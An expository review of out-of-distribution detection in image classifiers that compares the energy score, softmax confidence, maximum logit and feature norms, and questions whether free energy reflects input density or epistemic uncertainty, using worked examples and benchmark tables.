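### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that classifiers detect new kinds of object mainly through the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. They state it for the maximum logit, but it also applies to the energy score when the two are close in value.

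In one test, a classifier learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the other four served as unfamiliar classes. Familiar images activated about 10 features above a value of 1, and unfamiliar images about 6. This fits the hypothesis that familiar inputs produce larger logits because they activate more of the learned features, but the features missing from unfamiliar images could have described the background rather than the object.

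They therefore trained another classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and added matching photographs from ImageNet. They blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. A feature that falls when the object is blurred responds to something in the object. They then took the unfamiliar image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average for familiar images. Features that respond to the object and have positive weights accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that the object normally suppresses and that have negative weights accounted for a further 1.1. All the other features that blurring affected accounted for about 0.2.

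Across 857 images from seven unfamiliar classes, the object-responsive features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. These features also explain the detector's mistakes, because they contributed more in the unfamiliar images with the highest maximum logits than in an average familiar image. Such cases were common enough to limit the AUROC to 67%.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis. If the score detects missing features, hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to chance. Training on more classes should improve the AUROC, because the network learns more features. On CIFAR-100, with ten familiar and ten unfamiliar classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the score used only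 the ten familiar logits.

Their remaining prediction, that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, has held up less well. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average and does not select the features relevant to each class. The maximum logit did better on all five of their datasets, but Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the two on 44 ImageNet classifiers and found the opposite on average, with an FPR95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 49.0% for the maximum logit. The blurring experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis because they examine the features directly.

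If the hypothesis is right, a low energy score means that the input activated few of the features the network learned. The score doesn't show whether the input contains anything new, so a partly hidden dog can score as low as an unknown animal. An input with a high score can also contain something new. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph of a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one will score highly because the familiar object activates its usual features. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This would not help with an unfamiliar object that shares most of its features with a training class. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap" when a classifier confuses new categories with similar familiar ones with high confidence.

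### Is the feature norm always larger for familiar inputs?

Park and colleagues explain the feature norm more mathematically. They measure it as the sum of the features' absolute values instead of the vector's length. In many networks no feature is negative, so this is just the sum of the features. They simplify the classifier by replacing each positive weight with +1 and each negative weight with −1. Suppose an image has the features (3, 0, 2, 0) and the simplified cat weights are (+1, −1, +1, −1). The cat logit is 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the feature norm because the active features are exactly those with positive cat weights. Park and colleagues prove that the norm approaches the simplified classifier's maximum logit as the match between active features and positive weights improves, and they confirm in a five-layer network that the difference shrinks during training.

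This explains why the feature norm behaves like a maximum logit, but not why either should be smaller for unfamiliar inputs. For that, Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory that, under certain conditions, classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

Their experiments with labels say more about the cause. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with different labels:

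| Labels | Are unfamiliar images separated from training images? | Does this extend to new familiar images? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual ten classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image and its altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, without altered copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| One class for all images | No | No |

Training a network to separate any classes, even randomly labeled ones, was enough to give the training images larger norms. But new images from the same source had larger norms only when training images with the same label had related content. A network trained on random labels probably learns features specific to individual images, which a new image is unlikely to activate.

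The feature norm is not a reliable sign of familiarity in every network. In Park and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 92% on CIFAR-10 but only 58% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The energy score reached 90% on the same ResNet-50, so most of the score's information must have come from which features were active and not from their total. When Park and colleagues divided the norm by the number of active features, its AUROC rose to 92%, so the unfamiliar images apparently activated more features, but more weakly. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's counts, in which familiar images had more active features except at the lowest thresholds.

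Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar images strongly activated its last block of layers, and their norms there overlapped heavily with those of familiar images. Norms from the previous block separated the two groups well. Park and colleagues had good results with the last layer of a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, but they trained their own network and calculated the norm differently. The type of network alone therefore does not determine whether the norm works. The energy score still achieved an average AUROC of 94% on Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18.

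Müller and Hein state that Park and colleagues' finding does not hold generally, and attribute it mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. They report that in some off-the-shelf pretrained ImageNet classifiers, unfamiliar inputs can have larger feature norms than familiar ones. In SwinV2-B, the classifier they examine most closely, a large share of the unfamiliar images do have fairly small norms. But the norms of familiar images also vary widely from class to class, so a small norm may reflect an image's class rather than its familiarity.

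When unfamiliar inputs have larger norms, familiar inputs need larger cosines for the energy score to rank them as more familiar. For example, if the weight vectors have length 1, an unfamiliar input with norm 12 and a largest cosine of 0.5 has a maximum logit of 6. A familiar input with norm 8 needs a cosine above 0.75 to exceed that.

### Why softmax confidence also falls

The feature norm and the cosines affect softmax confidence as well. Pearce and colleagues began with a puzzle: critics often say that softmax confidence cannot reveal what a network has not learned, yet it detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, well above guessing. To explain this, they simplify the classifier by assuming evenly spaced weight vectors of equal length and equal cosines for all classes except the top one. If the weight vectors have length 1,

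softmax confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h(x)‖(c + 1/(K − 1))))

where c is the largest cosine. With three classes, reducing the norm from 8 to 2 and the cosine from 1 to 0.3 lowers the confidence from almost 100% to 71% and the energy score from 8.00 to 0.94. Both scores fall when the features are weaker or match no class well, although confidence saturates at high norms.

Without evenly spaced last-layer weights, a network can learn its classes almost perfectly and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last-layer weights of a digit network in several arrangements and trained the remaining layers. Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6% in every case. When they tested the networks on images of clothing, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 99% with evenly spaced weights but only 70% to 74% with three uneven arrangements.

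They also estimated why softmax scores fail, using a ResNet-18 trained separately on each of five image datasets. The average AUROC was 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of these points to unfamiliar inputs in regions where softmax is overconfident and to familiar inputs that are ambiguous between classes. They attribute the other 7.4 to familiar and unfamiliar inputs with overlapping feature vectors. This split depends on how accurately they modelled the distribution of familiar features.

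The energy score cannot correct this overlap, because two inputs with the same feature vector have the same logits. Only a network with different features could separate them. Pearce and colleagues found almost no overlap in networks pretrained on ImageNet, but they compared very different collections, such as satellite images and photographs of pets.

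## Is free energy a measure of how likely an input is?

Several papers say that the energy score measures how likely an input is, which is a more ambitious reason for trusting it than the size of the logits. "Likely" here refers to probability density, p(x), which is high where a source produces many inputs and low where it produces few. If the energy score followed the density of the training data, a low score would mean that the training source rarely produces such inputs.

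### How logits define a density

Grathwohl and colleagues use the logits to define a joint density of inputs and labels:

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Adding this up over the labels gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = exp S(x) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp S(x) over every possible input (an integral, if inputs are continuous). Taking logarithms gives

−log p(x) = F(x) + log Z

Nobody can calculate Z for images because that would require running the network on every possible image. But log Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by free energy is the same as ranking them by p(x).

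Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs and that softmax confidence is not. Akhavan Attar and colleagues go further, stating in Proposition 2.1 that free energy is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is "linearly proportional" to −log p(x).

The equation is true by definition, and other scores satisfy similar equations. For example, let b(x) be the average brightness of an image, and define a density q(x) as exp b(x) divided by a normalizing constant. Then −log q(x) equals −b(x) plus a constant, so brightness is perfectly aligned with the density defined from it. Softmax confidence passes the same test if we define a density proportional to the confidence. It fails Liu and colleagues' test only because they define p(x) from the energy score.

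Free energy measures how likely an input is only if the density implied by the model resembles the density of the data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues assume that it does when they write that typical examples, from high-density regions of the data, receive low energy. They cite Liu and colleagues, but that paper's argument from the training loss is about whether the scores of training examples go up. It doesn't show that common examples end up with higher scores than rare ones.

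An ordinary classifier has little reason to make the two densities agree. The joint density splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Cross-entropy training improves only the class probabilities that a classifier assigns to an input. The best prediction for an image depends on how often each label goes with such images, not on how common the images are. If we collected ten times as many photographs of white cats, all correctly labelled, white cats would have a higher density in the data, but the ideal class probabilities for a white cat would not change.

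### A classifier can imply any density

The spare degree of freedom in the logits turns this into a proof. Add a number g(x), which can differ from input to input, to all the logits:

f′_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x)

Like a constant shift, this changes no probability, so the loss on every training example stays the same. The energy score becomes S(x) + g(x), so the implied density is now proportional to p(x) exp g(x). To obtain any density q(x) that is positive everywhere, we can set

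g(x) = log q(x) − S(x)

because the new energy score is then exactly log q(x). The training loss therefore cannot favour the correct density over any other.

Imagine a world with only three possible inputs and a classifier for cats and dogs. Adding 5 to both logits of the house number gives:

| Input | Logits | Softmax confidence | Implied probability | Implied probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
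| Cat photograph | (4, 0) | 98.2% | 48.4% | 8.4% |
| Dog photograph | (0, 4) | 98.2% | 48.4% | 8.4% |
| House number | (1, 0), then (6, 5) | 73.1% | 3.2% | 83.2% |

The two classifiers make the same predictions with the same confidence, but one implies that house numbers are rare and the other implies that they make up most inputs.

Elflein (2021) makes the same objection with a different argument in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. Dirichlet prior networks are classifiers that output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. This distribution has one positive parameter per class, which can be set to exp f_k(x). The average class probabilities are then the softmax probabilities. The sum of the parameters, exp S(x), is the precision, which controls how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. Low precision means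 high uncertainty about which class probabilities are right, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty.

The energy score is therefore the logarithm of both a precision and an unnormalised density, which seems to support Akhavan Attar and colleagues' reading. But Elflein notes that multiplying all the numbers by the same factor leaves the average unchanged, so cross-entropy training makes the precision meaningless. Prior networks avoid this problem because their loss also sets targets for the precision, high for familiar examples and low for unfamiliar ones.

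### What happens far from the training data

Another problem appears when inputs lie far from the data. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Elflein restates a 2019 lemma by Hein and colleagues that if we keep scaling up any nonzero input, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If even one rises, the energy score rises without limit.

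Suppose that each input is a single number. Cats cluster around 2 and dogs around −2, in equal numbers, and each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The density of cats is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2), which equals exp(2x) × exp(−x²/2) times a constant. For dogs, exp(−2x) replaces exp(2x). The logits 2x for cat and −2x for dog therefore give exactly the right class probabilities, and no classifier could have a lower expected loss. The energy score is

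S(x) = log(exp(2x) + exp(−2x))

and the true density of the data satisfies

log(true density) = S(x) − x²/2 + constant

The term −x²/2 makes the true density decrease as x moves away from the data. This term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in softmax, and the classifier can classify correctly without learning it.

| x | True density | Energy score | S(x) − x²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.054 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
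| 2 (centre of the cats) | 0.200 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 10.00 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 0.0000000000000025 | 20.00 | −30.00 |

The energy score correctly places 0 below 2, but it places 10 far above both. The integral of exp S(x) from −B to B is exp(2B) − exp(−2B), which grows without limit as B grows, so if inputs are unbounded, Z is infinite and the implied density does not exist. If inputs must lie between −10 and 10, the density exists, but 86% of its mass lies below −9 or above 9. Only 0.0006% lies between −4 and 4, where about 98% of the data lie. Softmax confidence also fails here, because it rises towards 100% in both directions.

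The same algebra applies to the feature vectors that enter a network's last layer. If each class forms a round Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common, the log density of a feature vector h(x) is S(x) − ‖h(x)‖²/2 plus a constant. So if two inputs have the same energy score S(x), the one with the longer feature vector is less likely.

Elflein trained a network with five hidden layers on 1,500 points from each of three Gaussian clusters in a plane. The network soon classified them with 100% accuracy, and its softmax confidence was low only near the boundaries between classes. The energy score and the density it implies increased with distance from the data, so a threshold on the score would have accepted distant points.

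Pixel values have limits, so Z is finite for images. But a simple programming mistake can send a network values outside the expected range. Elflein imitated one by leaving pixels between 0 and 255 instead of rescaling them to between 0 and 1. The test used a clothing-image classifier fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues' method, with random noise as the unfamiliar examples. Its energy score had an area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, of 30.69%, where 100% is perfect. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 30.69% is the value when every unfamiliar image scores above every familiar one. The implied density grew exponentially over the range Elflein examined. Elflein infers that Z would be infinite for this model, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' probabilistic argument.

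### Do training and architecture restrict the density?

Training with plain gradient descent and weight decay tends to keep the mean logit nearly constant, as derived earlier, which rules out most arbitrary choices of g(x). This reasonably answers the first objection, but it doesn't make the implied density correct. With a constant mean logit, the energy score depends only on the softmax probabilities, so two inputs with the same probabilities must have the same implied density, however common each one really is. In the one-dimensional classifier, for example, the logits 2x and −2x have a mean of zero everywhere, but the energy score is still highest where there are no data.

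A change to the architecture can stop the energy score from rising as we scale up an input. Elflein proves that if the last layer receives features that are never negative, and all its weights are negative, the score falls without limit, provided the features keep growing. The implied density then falls to zero.

We can build such a layer for the cats and dogs. One feature is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other is −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Give the cat logit the weights −2 and −6, and the dog logit the weights −6 and −2. The difference between the logits is still 4x, so the class probabilities don't change. Z is now 4/3, so the density exists even without bounds on x. But the density peaks at 0, halfway between the classes, where it is 109 times as high as at 2. In the true data, inputs near 0 are only about a quarter as common as inputs near 2. So a density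 that decreases far from the data can still fail to match how common inputs are elsewhere.

### Training the energy score as a density

The most direct reply is to train p(x) along with the class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues do this with JEM (short for Joint Energy-based Model), which keeps the structure of a classifier but also tries to raise log p(x) for the training images. Since log p(x) = S(x) − log Z, this means raising the energy score of training images relative to that of all other images. Z itself is out of reach, but its effect on training can be estimated from images that the model considers likely:

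gradient of log p(x) = gradient of S(x) − average gradient of S(x′)

where the average is over images x′ drawn from the model's own density.

At each training step, JEM computes the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled photographs. It also generates images, starting each one from a store of 10,000 images generated earlier or, 5% of the time, from random noise. It then adjusts the pixels in 20 steps, each of which moves the image towards a higher energy score and adds a little noise. Finally, it updates the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, raise the energy scores of the photographs and lower those of the generated images.

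This prevents the logits from being shifted freely. If a shift gave a high score to images unlike the training data, the generating steps should tend to produce such images, and training would lower their scores. But 20 steps are too few to draw exact samples, so the gradient is only approximate. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged, and that they had to restart it with lower learning rates or more regularization. They also warn that, without Z, it can be hard to verify that the model is learning.

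If density explains why the energy score works, training the score to be a density should improve it. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first three rows appear in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and the last is from Grathwohl and colleagues. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and CelebA images of faces.

| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
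| JEM, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 93% | 85% | 62% |

JEM's log density is its energy score minus a constant, so the two rank inputs identically. Within JEM, the energy score therefore does worse than softmax confidence on all three datasets, by 22 points on SVHN. The energy score works much better on SVHN with an ordinary classifier, which isn't trained to model the inputs.

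A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Liu and colleagues' paper, asked why the energy score does so much better than JEM's log density if they differ only by a constant. The reviewer later accepted Liu and colleagues' reply. In the paper, they say that JEM has to estimate normalized densities, which can be difficult and unstable. JEM may therefore have learned the density badly, and a better estimate might still detect unfamiliar inputs well.

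But Glow, a generative model that computes its density exactly, with no unknown constant, did even worse. In Grathwohl and colleagues' tests, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, meaning that it gave the SVHN house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 95% of pairs. Liu and colleagues cite such failures as a reason to use a classifier's energy instead of a generative model's density. This is in tension with their claim that the energy score is good because it follows density. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the energy score would have the same failures, since it was supposed to be aligned with the density.

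Elflein's clothing classifiers give a more mixed picture. These are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | JEM, log density |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 97.5% | 48.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 78.8% |
| Letters in various fonts | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| Images of a single shade | 98.2% | 45.3% |
| Random noise | 87.1% | 67.4% |
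| Japanese characters without rescaling | 33.7% | 95.1% |

JEM's results varied widely between training runs, by up to 18 points either way for the single shades. Still, training for density greatly improved results on the extreme pixel values, where the theory predicts that ordinary classifiers fail, and made them worse on everything else.

### Would the true density be enough?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that even a perfect p(x) would not settle whether an input is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

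(density of x among unfamiliar inputs) / (density of x among familiar inputs)

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the ratio. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio rises steadily with x, so the best detector ranks inputs by x alone, with an AUROC of 92%. Ranking by the exact density of the familiar inputs gives only 86%, because −3 then ranks as more suspicious than 2 even though −3 almost certainly came from the familiar source.

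Ranking inputs by p(x) is correct if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, because the numerator of the density ratio is then constant. We could assume an even spread because we don't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but what counts as "evenly" depends on how we write the inputs down. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x² is not, because it falls below 0.25 half the time. Such a change of scale changes p(x) but not the ratio of densities.

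Density also reflects distinctions that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset of familiar inputs with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed could assign every dog a likelihood 100 times lower than every cat's, although both are equally familiar when the goal is to detect other animals.

Researchers tested the link between density and detection by fitting a Gaussian cluster to each ImageNet class, using features from a ResNet-50. They then deliberately worsened the fit by making the clusters gradually more spherical. The familiar data became less likely under the model, but detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step. With another type of generative model, trained on faces, improving the fit at first helped detection of CIFAR-10 images but later harmed it.

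### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object more broadly to scores based on logits. A classifier learns which of its labels best fits an input, while a detector has to decide whether the input came from another source. Li and colleagues argue that the answers to these two questions differ in two situations, and that changing the score's formula cannot fix this.

A classifier can label an unfamiliar input with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks. Its training did not require it to learn what separates a dog from a truck. Larger networks made similar mistakes, and images of striped textures were almost impossible to tell from ImageNet photographs using any of the scores they tried.

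In the other situation, a familiar input fits several labels. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one kind of object. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%.

This second criticism applies more clearly to softmax confidence than to the energy score. The ambiguous photograph from earlier, with logits (10, 9.5, 0), has low confidence but a high energy score. In practice, though, the energy score still had this problem. Li and colleagues report that, across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score, softmax confidence and the maximum logit all had an average FPR95 above 60%. A likely reason is that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, as described earlier.

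To estimate this overlap, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gives it information that a real detector lacks. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might separate the same features better. The best ordinary score did worse than the linear classifier, so overlapping features were not the only source of the ordinary scores' errors.

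Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, both softmax confidence and the energy score had an FPR95 of about 95%, no better than guessing. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so there is little reason to reject its sentence pairs if the model classifies them correctly. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to detect a change in its inputs or to perform well despite it.

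Their argument shows why the energy score has no general guarantee. The score can still be useful, because a network may well learn features that unfamiliar inputs happen to lack. How often this occurs depends on the training classes and the unfamiliar inputs.

### Does free energy measure epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the disagreement among many networks that all fit the training data plausibly. To measure it, we average their predictions, take the entropy of the average, and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 10%, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37. If both give it 50%, the disagreement is zero, because the image is ambiguous but the predictions are the same.

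Free energy comes from a single network, so it cannot measure this disagreement. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the free energy without changing any of the probabilities in the definition. To get from −log p(x) to epistemic uncertainty, Akhavan Attar and colleagues must assume that the implied density follows the density of the data and that epistemic uncertainty is highest where data are scarce. The cat and dog example shows that the first assumption can fail even for an ideal classifier. The second is plausible, but a rare input, such as a cat of an unusual colour, can be easy to classify.

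Li and colleagues doubt that even true epistemic uncertainty can identify unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so the disagreement between plausible weights would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a range of plausible weights for the last layer. Detection worsened as they added training data. But their experiment kept the earlier layers fixed, which makes it easier to determine the remaining weights from the data. Entire networks could agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree on others, in which case more data would not remove the disagreement.

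Akhavan Attar and colleagues' prediction sets do not depend on whether free energy measures how likely an input is. The sets would keep their guaranteed chance of containing the true label if any other positive weight calculated from the input replaced the one based on free energy. Free energy only has to order inputs usefully from easy to hard.

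## Which score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better in tests?

On everyday photographs, the energy score often does better than softmax confidence when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training data, and the two scores do about equally well when those images resemble the training data. The size of the difference, and sometimes which score does better, depends on the network, the unfamiliar images used and whether the metric is FPR95 or AUROC.

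### The first comparison

Liu and colleagues computed both scores from the same trained WideResNets, image classifiers with unusually wide layers, so differences in training can't explain their results. On average, the energy score reduced the FPR95 by about 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on CIFAR-100, but raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC by only 1 point. It also reduced the FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83% for a network trained on the SVHN house numbers.

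For the two CIFAR networks, the unfamiliar images came from six sets. Textures contains close-ups of patterns, and all the others except SVHN contain photographs of scenes. Each cell gives the result for softmax confidence, then for the energy score:

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% → 52.8% | 88.5% → 85.2% | 83.3% → 79.4% | 73.3% → 76.3% |
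| SVHN | 48.5% → 35.6% | 91.9% → 91.0% | 84.6% → 85.8% | 71.4% → 74.0% |
| Places365 | 59.5% → 40.1% | 88.2% → 89.9% | 82.8% → 80.6% | 73.8% → 75.4% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.8% → 8.3% | 95.7% → 98.4% | 66.5% → 35.3% | 83.8% → 93.5% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.2% → 27.6% | 91.4% → 94.2% | 82.4% → 79.5% | 75.4% → 79.2% |
| iSUN | 56.0% → 33.7% | 89.8% → 92.6% | 82.8% → 81.0% | 75.5% → 78.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score has a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence for every set of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, about three quarters of the average improvement comes from LSUN-Crop. Across the other five sets, the energy score lowers the FPR95 by an average of only 1.9 points. The FPR95 stays near 80% with either score, so a detector would accept about four out of five unfamiliar images.

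### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

On the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score improves the FPR95 for Textures and SVHN but worsens the AUROC. Both metrics can be calculated from each unfamiliar image's rank, which is the percentage of familiar images that score below it. One metric can improve while the other worsens because the FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images with a rank above 5%, while the AUROC is 100% minus the average rank of all unfamiliar images.

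Suppose one score rates five of ten unfamiliar images as more familiar than 10% of the familiar images, and the other five as less familiar than all of them. Its FPR95 is 50% and its AUROC is 95%. Another score rates two of the ten as more familiar than 60% of the familiar images, and the other eight as less familiar than all of them. Its FPR95 is better, at 20%, because fewer unfamiliar images pass the threshold, but its AUROC is worse, at 88%, because the two that pass score above most of the familiar images.

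Similarly, fewer images from Textures pass the 95% threshold with the energy score than with softmax confidence, but those that pass rank higher. The published averages imply that the average share of familiar photographs these images outscore is between 24% and 28% with the energy score, compared with between 16% and 19% with softmax confidence.

This matters to an operator who wants a stricter threshold. The energy score's AUROC on Textures is 3.3 points lower than softmax confidence's, and thresholds that accept more than 95% of familiar images can account for at most 2.0 of those points. Softmax confidence must therefore accept fewer textures than the energy score at some stricter threshold. The FPR95 describes one threshold that a system might plausibly use, while the AUROC averages over many that nobody would use, such as one that rejects 90% of familiar inputs. Neither number is enough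 to choose a score for a system with a different threshold.

### Near and far inputs

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark that tests about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. It excludes LSUN-Resize because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Removing LSUN-Resize from Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison would reduce the average improvement in FPR95 only from 18.0 to 16.7 points, so the artifacts don't explain their result.

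The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes from Places365. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 1,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet and Places365 because those images overlapped with the training classes.

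ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to decide by content which unfamiliar images count as near, so they grouped the unfamiliar sets by how well detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score lower on near images in the ImageNet benchmarks partly because of how the groups were chosen, but this grouping doesn't determine whether energy or softmax confidence does better within each group.

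For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet they used one ResNet-50 with published weights from torchvision, a software library. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Near, softmax confidence | Near, energy score | Far, softmax confidence | Far, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
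| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 87.58% | 90.73% | 91.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 80.91% | 77.76% | 79.77% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 82.50% | 90.13% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.02% | 75.89% | 85.23% | 89.47% |

The energy score is better on far images in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.2 points. On near images it is better only for CIFAR-100, and no difference exceeds 0.9 points. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On CIFAR-10, for example, the energy score's far AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.92 points across the three training runs, about twice its advantage over softmax confidence. On ImageNet-200, however, softmax confidence is better on near images by 0.84 points, much more than the variation between runs, which was about 0.05 points for each score.

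The CIFAR-100 results also show that images that look very different from the training images to a person can still be hard for a network to detect as unfamiliar. Both scores detect digits, textures and scenes less well than they detect objects from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

### Why far images benefit more

A likely explanation is that a far image usually activates few of the features the network has learned, so its logits are small even if one is clearly larger than the others. A near image can activate enough features of the classes it resembles to have logits as high as a familiar image's. If it resembles two classes, softmax confidence falls but the energy score rises.

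A classifier for cats, dogs and cars might produce the logits below. Each set has a mean of zero, so the mean logit doesn't affect the comparison.

| Image | Logits | Energy score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cat | (6, 0, −6) | 6.00 | 99.75% |
| Fox (near) | (5, 6.5, −11.5) | 6.70 | 81.8% |
| Striped texture (far) | (4.8, −2.4, −2.4) | 4.80 | 99.85% |

The energy score correctly places the texture below the cat but places the fox above it. Softmax confidence makes the opposite mistakes.

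Zhang and colleagues' results for the maximum logit fit this explanation. The maximum logit ignores the smaller logits, so it should do better on near images if those logits make the images look too familiar. On near images, it beat the energy score by 0.14 points on CIFAR-100, 0.40 on ImageNet-200 and 0.57 on the full ImageNet, but trailed it by 0.06 on CIFAR-10. These differences are small, and near images could also be hard to detect because their features overlap with those of familiar images.

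Zhang and colleagues also tested softmax confidence after dividing the logits by a fitted temperature. On ImageNet-200, this raised its AUROC on far images to 90.82%, close to the energy score's 90.86%. On the full ImageNet, the far AUROC rose to 87.56%, closing just over half of the gap between plain softmax confidence and the energy score. On near images, the temperature-scaled version beat the energy score on both datasets, with AUROCs of 83.69% on ImageNet-200 and 77.14% on the full ImageNet. As with ODIN, these gains show that the softmax probabilities still contain some information that softmax confidence discards. An operator willing to fit a temperature may gain little from switching to the energy score, which needs no fitting.

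### Results for individual sets

Averages over several unfamiliar sets can hide large differences. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained two types of network on CIFAR-100 and compared the scores on seven unfamiliar sets. These are the AUROCs for softmax confidence, then the energy score:

| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet-101 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 82.9% → 93.5% | 79.1% → 87.9% |
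| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.0% → 77.6% | 70.8% → 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 75.1% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 77.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 70.5% → 73.8% | 69.6% → 69.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 66.8% → 69.0% | 65.2% → 64.0% |
| Textures | 71.5% → 69.0% | 72.4% → 73.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 76.6% → 75.8% | 73.8% → 67.8% |

The energy score has a large advantage over softmax confidence on LSUN, the largest of any dataset for both networks. LSUN-Crop also gave the largest advantage in Liu and colleagues' test. On Textures and SUN, the better score depends on the network, even though both networks learned the same classes. On iNaturalist, softmax confidence is better on both networks, by 6 points on the WideResNet. The choice of test datasets can therefore change which score looks better.

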